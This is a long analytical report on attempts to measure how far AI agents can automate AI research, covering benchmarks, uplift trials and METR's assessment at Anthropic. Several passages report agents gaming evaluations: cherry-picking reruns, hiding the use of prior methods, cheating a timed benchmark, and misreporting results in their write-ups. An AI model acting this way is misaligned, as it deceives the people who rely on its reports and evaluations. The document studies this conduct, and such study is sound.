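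On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. But it made training much slower, and developers care how good a model gets in a given time. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the changes that fell within the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one in its write-up.

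Both models had inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Results vary randomly between runs, so this makes a useless method look good. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 points above the true value. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also described the supposedly new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they did little or already existed. A company using such agents would need people to check every result, which would take up much of the time it hoped to save.

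Before Owen and Bye finished, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly re-creating SDPO. It searched the starting code for the method's name but never mentioned SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several disappointing experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. In a separate run, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

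Fable 5.1 therefore lacked more than ideas. It apparently identified a method that worked, but abandoned it when its own implementation did badly, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected a bug in the code.

The comparison sets a higher bar for the models than it seems to, though. Human researchers tried many ideas that year, and SDPO is one of those that worked. Most research teams would probably not match it either with the same chips and no hint. The test also covers only one method, so a model that failed here might do well on another. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with more papers, and they think recent models already score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

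### Two papers their rivals rejected

Unlike InnovationEval, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent without giving it a number to improve. In this "shadow evaluation", the agent was given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and wrote its own paper on each. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. The agent can't look up the answers, and the graders have spent months on the same questions.

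The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect failures in a certain class of neural network. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credits, and access to the open web. It completed all the engineering without human help. The authors gave the personality paper two out of six and the other paper one out of six, both clear rejections. The highest mark on any criterion was three out of four, for the personality paper's originality. They mainly criticized unprincipled choices of data and experiments, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

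Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and found five recurring failures.

| Failure | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what counts as an answer | Rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | Added caveats when AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, instead of changing the design |
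| Failure to backtrack | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards |
| Poor awareness of resources | Rushed the early exploration and finished with hours left and more than half the model budget unspent |
| Instruction drift | Ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, when to seek reviews and how long the paper could be |

The third and fourth failures are surprising together because the agents had the time, money and reason to start again. Over dozens of rounds of revision, their automated self-review never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, so the agents were better at detecting bad research than at repairing it.

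Earlier claims of automated research relied on ordinary peer review, which is a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance that at least one gets in. In 2025, one of three workshop papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, scored above the acceptance threshold.

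Shadow evaluation has its own biases. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Six days is also short compared with the months the authors had spent. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, some outside experts blamed the software around the model and thought that tighter constraints on the agent would have solved part of the problem. But Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the software is unlikely to explain most of them. This result is weak evidence about models released since August.

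In InnovationEval, the agents inflated their scores. In the shadow evaluations, which had no score, they kept narrowing their claims in response to criticism until the conclusions meant very little, though Huxiu reports that they caught their own fabrications and didn't exploit loopholes. In both experiments, the agents produced something that could pass as a finished paper, but a company would have learned almost nothing from it.

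### A record on a two-second task

The best counter-evidence comes from a much smaller problem, classifying the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. Engineers compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on this task as fast as possible on a single chip, and the record was 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 got five attempts, each with 100 million tokens and no internet access. Its best solution took 1.83 seconds, 7.6% less than the record.

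Fable 5 began training on shrunken images, which take less computation, then moved to full-size ones. Engineers had long used this trick on larger image collections, but none of the published CIFAR records used it. Four of the five attempts used some form of it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. Both considered the trick but did not try it, in Opus 4.8's case on the mistaken assumption that an existing solution already included it.

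This is a small example of what Patel expects across AI development, where an agent applies a known idea in a neighbouring area and tests it. The difference between the two generations is also encouraging for him. But this test takes two seconds, so an agent can try almost anything, whereas testing a post-training method takes a whole post-training run.

Fable 5 also cheated, which made its improvement appear to be 22%, nearly three times the real figure, before humans checked the results. It prepared data before the clock started, resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine, and left the chip idle for a minute to let it cool. In its notes, it used the word "genuine" only for the real speed-ups, so it could evidently distinguish them from the cheats.

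FrontierML, which Synthetic Sciences released in November, lies between these extremes. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes 25 machine-learning research challenges, for which an agent gets 12 hours and access to H100 chips. As in real research, the agent has to develop its own experiments and measures of success. All five models in the first round fell below the target. Twelve hours is little time for research, so this result is weaker evidence against the models than the six-day shadow evaluations. But it suggests that having to choose a measure causes trouble even on short projects.

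### Why 65% is a failing grade

Of these experiments, the leading models scored highest on the Epoch Automation Reports, which test models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met, on average, 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

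At a score of 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. The score is also a poor measure of how much progress remains, because models may have met the easier criteria first, such as suggesting promising research directions. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. This error counted as only one missed criterion, but it made the conclusion wrong.

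The average also leaves out some progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If evaluators drop each task once models master it, the average on the remaining tasks can stay near 65% even as models automate more of the job. The number of tasks that have passed 100% is therefore a better measure of automation than the average score. In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job and found that AI failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

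### Developers with and without AI

Models that can't complete a project on their own may still save people time. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up its users. METR measured uplift by asking experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. In data from February to June 2025, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84.

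METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now appeared to save some time. The table converts the changes in task time into uplift.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Uplift | Confidence interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
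| Second trial, new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |

Both later intervals include 1, so chance could explain either result. METR still thinks the true uplift was probably higher, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. More of them declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

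The effect can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts 70 of them to 54 minutes each and the other 30 to 18 minutes each. If the developer submits only the first 70 to the trial, the measured uplift is 1.11. Over all 100 tasks, the total time falls from 100 hours to 72, an uplift of 1.39.

Other problems in the trial are harder to correct for. Some developers ran several agents at once, which makes it unclear how long any one task took. Some chose different kinds of work when they had AI, so a large time saving may have been worth little if they would otherwise have skipped the task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

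Even an accurate figure would measure only the speed of programming. If programming takes up half of a researcher's time, doing it 1.22 times as fast makes the researcher about 10% faster overall. Progress at the company would speed up by less if a shortage of chips delays experiments.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the participation problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone works on the same problem and everyone gets AI, but some people get an older model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiment only compares two models, it doesn't measure how fast people would be without AI.

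### Why a percentage doesn't convert into orders of magnitude

How many OOMs of effective compute it would take to raise Sol's score from 15% to 100% depends on how the score rises with compute. A forecaster can't infer that from a single score.

| Assumption about SDPO's gain | OOMs from 15% to 100% | Years at 1.2–1.7 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| The share achieved doubles with each OOM | 2.7 | 1.6–2.3 |
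| The share rises by 10 points with each OOM | 8.5 | 5.0–7.1 |
| The share stays near 15% until a model has the right idea | Unknown | Unknown |

The third assumption is the most realistic for a test of invention. Shrinking the images helped Fable 5 as soon as it tried the idea, but Opus 4.8 thought of it and gained nothing. When a score moves in jumps, its level before a jump can't be used to predict its level afterward.

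The percentage also depends on which human result counts as 100%. If Epoch AI had picked a paper with a third of SDPO's gain, the same work by Sol would have scored 45%. Percentages from different tests are even harder to compare, because 65% of Epoch AI's criteria and 15% of SDPO's gain are fractions of unrelated things.

A conversion would require running the same task on several generations of models, and giving each of them several budgets. The evaluator could then fit an equation such as

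score = a + b × log₁₀(effective training compute) + c × log₁₀(budget)

where the budget covers both the model's thinking and its experiments. Suppose each OOM of effective compute adds 20 points and each tenfold increase in budget adds 10. A model at 15% would then need 85/20, or about 4.3, more OOMs of effective compute to match the human result on the same budget. With a hundred times the budget, it would need about 3.3. The two slopes would also tell a company whether to spend its next dollar on training a better model or on running the present one for longer.

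METR's fixed-task experiment provides one step of such a series. Fable 5 was available by August 2026, at most about six months after Opus 4.6. Effective compute usually grows by 0.6–0.85 OOMs in six months, so an OOM would make people 2.0 to 2.7 times as fast at this task. But we can't tell from two models whether the next OOM would have the same effect, and speeding up a person is different from replacing one. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of choosing experiments covered more model generations and measured compute directly, but it also used small problems.

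When researchers repeat a task on later models, the models may already know the answer, as InnovationEval found. The simplest remedy is to run old and new models together on a fresh task each time, for as long as companies keep the old models available. Epoch AI could choose a paper too recent for any of the models to have seen and test five generations on it in the same month.

### How much research a dollar buys

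METR's "expenditure horizon" comes closest to this design. It is the budget at which people and an agent make equal progress on the same problem, with the agent making more progress on smaller budgets and people making more on larger ones. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern, so such a budget usually exists.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have reduced the time from 45 minutes to less than two. At least one technique from the contest, an optimiser called Muon, has since spread widely, so the contest has some relevance to frontier work. Interviews with two leading contestants, along with estimates by a model, suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

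Six models then started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each to spend on thinking and experiments over five days. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best. It was level with people at $3,300, where both had gained about 1.3%, and it ended with a gain of about 1.5%. People would have gained about 4% for the full $10,000.

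The agents fell behind because each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to their gain but doubled the human gain. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly clears them, and running it again on the same tree doesn't help. People spent a lot of time on ideas that failed, but they kept finding new ones. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, mostly changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he admired GPT-5.5's redesign of the program's data loading. He would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

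These results include several of the things needed for a conversion into OOMs. All the models had the same starting point, METR recorded progress at every level of spending, and the human comparison is a curve instead of a single finished paper. The models also span several generations, with the horizon rising from nothing to thousands of dollars between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8.

However, the horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR considers this cost highly uncertain, partly because contestants borrow ideas from papers, and nobody has counted the time that went into them. The agents' own gains don't depend on the estimate, so a forecaster would do better to compare the models' spending curves directly. For example,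 a newer model that reaches a 1% gain for a tenth of what its predecessor spent has cut the budget needed by one OOM.

The horizon would also be undefined at the point that matters most to forecasters, because the curves would never cross if an agent kept up with people at every budget. METR notes that if this happened across all of frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automating the field.

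METR can't report each model's effective training compute because the companies keep it private, so the curves show how fast agents are improving per generation or per month, but not per OOM. An outsider can assume the usual growth rates, as in the calculation for Fable 5 above, but the answer is then subject to all the uncertainty about algorithmic progress. A company could do the calculation properly with its own models.

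The experiments also lack scale. Training the NanoGPT model takes less than two minutes, and each contestant spent only a few thousand dollars on chips across all their records. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". At a frontier company, the bottleneck may well be compute instead. OpenRSI, an early-stage project with partners at several American universities, is preparing larger tasks in which agents try to improve on human recipes for training real models. Each run takes between 5,800 and 20,900 H100-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the largest uses about 3 × 10²² FLOP, still four OOMs less than was used to train Grok 4.

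Running five generations of models four times each on a task of that size would take about 420,000 chip-hours, or $830,000 at $2 an hour, excluding the cost of the models' own tokens. An AI company could easily afford this, but it is a large sum for the universities and non-profits that have run most of these experiments.

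## What observation inside AI companies shows

AI companies know how much compute each of their models took to train, they have scores for unreleased models, and their researchers use AI on real projects every day. Outsiders have to guess at much of this. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published some of this information, and Anthropic let METR see much more. Most of it is about how fast models are improving and how much of the improvement is due to AI.

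### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI usage and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

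METR's public estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

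When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR also guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but readers have little means of checking this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Even people who saw this evidence disagreed or were unsure about it, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

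In the public version of an earlier document, Anthropic said in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. In its comments on the document, METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

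Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company crosses when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models may already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it might soon meet the threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, Anthropic (2026) said it had now met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

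### The jump at Mythos

People had argued about a speed-up at Anthropic since April, when the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview showed the model well above the AECI trend. Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' scores and tried different dates for the bend. Growth rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, with the bend at Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4, with the bend at Opus 4.6. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the 4.3-fold figure depends almost entirely on one model.

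Anthropic credited human research. It had interviewed the people responsible, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. But the company admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspected that larger or better pre-training was a substantial cause of the jump, and guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That is twice the figure for Grok 4, but no more than the industry's long-run trend in training compute would predict for spring 2026. A larger run could therefore explain the jump only if Anthropic had previously used less compute than that trend implies, which is possible. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the trend from before the jump, as one would expect if the jump came from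 a bigger model and not from faster progress at Anthropic.

Anthropic had also argued that even if AI had caused the jump, an earlier, weaker model would have been responsible, so the jump would be little evidence of Mythos's own effect. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replies that this is backwards, because if a weaker model speeds up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

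Later models have made a one-off jump harder to believe. Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

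LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If that is right, part of the 1.9 figure came from a one-time gain, and forecasters should extrapolate at about 1.6 times the earlier slope.

### Chips, reinforcement learning or AI

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in it didn't cause the speed-up. Public numbers support this. At the standard rates, training compute contributed 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to a yearly total of 1.2–1.7 OOMs before October 2025. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, compute would have had to contribute 1.9–2.4 OOMs a year for the total to double. That is 80- to 250-fold growth a year, whereas Anthropic's spending on compute of all kinds was growing about fourfold. The company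 could have moved chips from other uses into training, but probably not on that scale.

Compute for experiments is a separate matter. Greenblatt assumes that

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula to argue that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company also buys them more chips for experiments. Suppose AI doubles research labour. On its own, this makes software progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles experiment compute relative to its previous plans, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI labour alone accounts for only 46% of the gain.

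AI arguably deserves credit for the extra experiments too, since it made them worth running. The distinction between AI's work and added compute still matters for forecasting, because a company can more easily give AI more of its work next year than keep increasing its share of the world's chips.

Another explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up came from large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's had earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes that progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time.

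This explanation fits the public data well. It would account for the lower figure of 1.4 that METR gets when it includes all developers, because the industry's earlier trend already contains OpenAI's speed-up. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the change in late 2025, and its 80% figure is for the present. Its reasons for that figure are mostly redacted.

Both explanations predict a line about twice as steep as before so far. From here, a late switch to reinforcement learning would leave the line at its new slope, while models that speed up a company's research should steepen it again as they improve. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this further steepening over the next year, but again much of the analysis is redacted.

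### Why doubling progress takes far more than twice the labour

Labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, has to be much larger than the resulting speed-up in AI progress, because researchers are only one input. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, any speed-up must come from algorithms. At the standard rates, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast as before. Cotra uses a rounder, slightly lower range of two to three times.

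Algorithmic progress in turn comes from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more uplift every month. Cotra guesses that the figure today may be about ten, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

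Greenblatt calls this kind of uplift serial labour acceleration. Tenfold acceleration means that AI helps a company as much as if every employee could think, write, code and hold meetings ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would have to coordinate and many would duplicate each other's work.

Greenblatt's version of the calculation attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If experiment compute stays on its old path,

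speed of AI progress = ⅔ × (labour uplift)^0.55 + ⅓

The table applies this to several estimates.

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's guess for spring 2026 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, spring 2026 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | Uplift needed to double progress, on Greenblatt's formula | 2.0 |
| 12 | Informal reports from Anthropic's staff, autumn 2026 | 2.9 |
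| 40 | Uplift needed to double progress, according to Anthropic in April | 5.4 |

Anthropic's figure of about 40 is hard to defend. This formula gives that figure only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which give a required uplift from 21 down to 3.7. The AI Futures Project's model puts the required uplift at about eight. If Anthropic's figure were right, METR would be unlikely to have found a doubling six months later.

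The row for twelvefold uplift is also too high. It gives progress 2.9 times as fast, while METR found about twice as fast. The difference may arise because the formula ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which Cotra includes. The staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Asking the staff

There are good reasons to doubt the fourfold figure from April. It came from an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. People chose from a list of options, and the question included an example with an uplift of 1.25, which might have influenced their answers. Anthropic later warned that quick reactions to a question like this were unlikely to be reliable, and that employees often do different work now than they did before.

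Greenblatt complains that Anthropic published the number without the question's wording. "Productivity uplift" can mean how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, how many more people the company would have to hire to get the same benefit, or what share of the work AI does. He thinks Anthropic's better-informed employees would have put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5 than to 4.

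Speed also overstates value when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, as they did in METR's second trial. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own May survey, defining value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find worthwhile. Speed can also understate value if AI lets people take on more valuable tasks than they could manage before.

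People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them slower. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it concluded that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the survey's small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Greenblatt still wants more and better surveys. He would prefer answers from a few employees who have thought carefully about what uplift means over answers from a representative sample, and ideally outsiders would ask the questions.

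### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to avoid opinions altogether by starting from how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so he used a standard economic formula that combines code with everything else a researcher does:

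research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which he took to be half. If AI gave no help with other work, eight times the code would multiply research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

This formula assumes that code can replace other work moderately well. Kwa tried other assumptions, which barely changed the answer. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time coding once it gets easier, so an eightfold rise in output means that they write 23 times as much code per hour. They have more time for the rest of the job, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a good replacement, they spend more time coding, so they write only 4.8 times as much per hour, and the uplift is 2.91. If AI helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, the uplift is between 2.3 and 2.7. By Greenblatt's formula,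 an uplift of 2.83 makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The weak point is the assumption that new code is worth as much as old code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early trial, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per finished task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about two. Researchers also write programs they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching agents run and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check.

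A reader of Kwa's post made a related objection, that their product development team can now test more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa thinks all these effects together would have to be very large to bring the uplift below two, and estimates it at about 2.5.

More recent figures are harder to interpret. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, reports from a company filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The baseline differs from the one Kwa used, and the counting method may too. Putting 45 into his equations gives an uplift between 3.7 and 12, depending on how well code replaces other work. For an eightfold increase in code, his estimate varied little with that assumption, but he notes that this was a mathematical coincidence, and it doesn't hold at 45-fold.

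The low end of that range also implies that engineers write code about 550 times as fast per hour, which is absurd. Either the uplift is large or much of the new code is nearly worthless. AECI growth somewhat supports the second possibility. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times Kwa's baseline in the fourth quarter of 2025 to over 45 times the 2024 level three quarters later, yet nostalgebraist describes the company's progress over that period as roughly a straight line. Ideas may have become harder to find just fast enough to cancel out a huge rise in uplift, but that would be another coincidence.

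### Shares of code and research

Companies also report how much of the work AI does. According to Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

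Neither share converts directly into uplift. If Claude did 26% of the work without taking any human time and didn't help with the rest, staff would get 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much done. The true uplift is higher because Claude also helps with the other 74%, but the share can't be used to calculate how much higher. Writing 90% of the code speeds engineers up by far less than ten times, since a person still has to decide what to build and find out whether it works.

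OpenAI's figures are more useful because they include failures. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

The trend agrees with METR's benchmark. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third at OpenAI too, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months equals two to three doublings of the time horizon, or one about every two and a half months.

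The horizons themselves differ at least tenfold. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while recent models reach about a work week on METR's tasks. As with the gap Naam found in company data, some of the difference probably arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take. The rest suggests that real research work is harder for models than the benchmarks are, even when it consists of coding.

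The success rates also depend on which tasks OpenAI's researchers choose to delegate. As the researchers come to trust the agents, they may delegate harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks aren't worth delegating, which would exaggerate it.

### OpenAI's loss curve

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the prediction error of models going back to GPT-3.5, measured after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. Companies normally keep this measure secret. Pachocki argued that they could use it to agree on common safety limits, and that this mattered more than keeping it from rivals.

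In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the error on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. The later rate is about seven times the earlier one.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation for the steep fall in error that doesn't depend on help from AI. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pre-training for two years. The bend coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI had fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used compute it could have used earlier, the error would have fallen steeply anyway. This seems the likelier explanation, and if it is correct, the fall should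 slow once OpenAI has caught up with its old trend.

Capability indices show no comparable bend for OpenAI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a lower prediction error doesn't always lead to a matching gain in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in reply and warned that the measure leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Measuring the speed-up with the loss curve would give an answer several times higher than measuring it with the ECI.

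### A faster rate and an unknown distance

If AECI rises in proportion to the OOMs of effective compute, METR's estimates imply the following times to close a 6-OOM gap. The calculation starts from a combined rate of 1.2 OOMs a year and holds the new pace constant.

| METR's estimate of the speed-up | Multiple of the old pace | OOMs a year | Years to close 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
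| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The main estimate roughly halves the time needed to cross any gap of known size, but none of these figures measures the gap between solving mathematics benchmarks and doing transformative research. AECI consists of benchmarks, many of which the best models have nearly mastered, and METR says it is uncertain how the index relates to broader real-world ability. A company's models could gain 29 points a year on such tests without getting much better at choosing which training method is worth a month of computing time.

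Uplift can be evidence about the distance itself, because it reflects how useful the models are in real research. Greenblatt wrote in spring that if he believed in a fourfold serial uplift, his median estimate of the time until an AC would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that existing models were closer to the milestone than he had thought, and only a little from expecting faster progress. Several forecasters have since moved their dates because of METR's report.

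Even a very large uplift doesn't mean that a SAR is near. In April, Anthropic said that its gains were mostly in engineering and much less in research judgement. If AI sped up engineering enormously but people still had to supply the judgement, uplift would be high and the hardest part of the gap would remain. METR reports that, without human help, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" that this could change soon.

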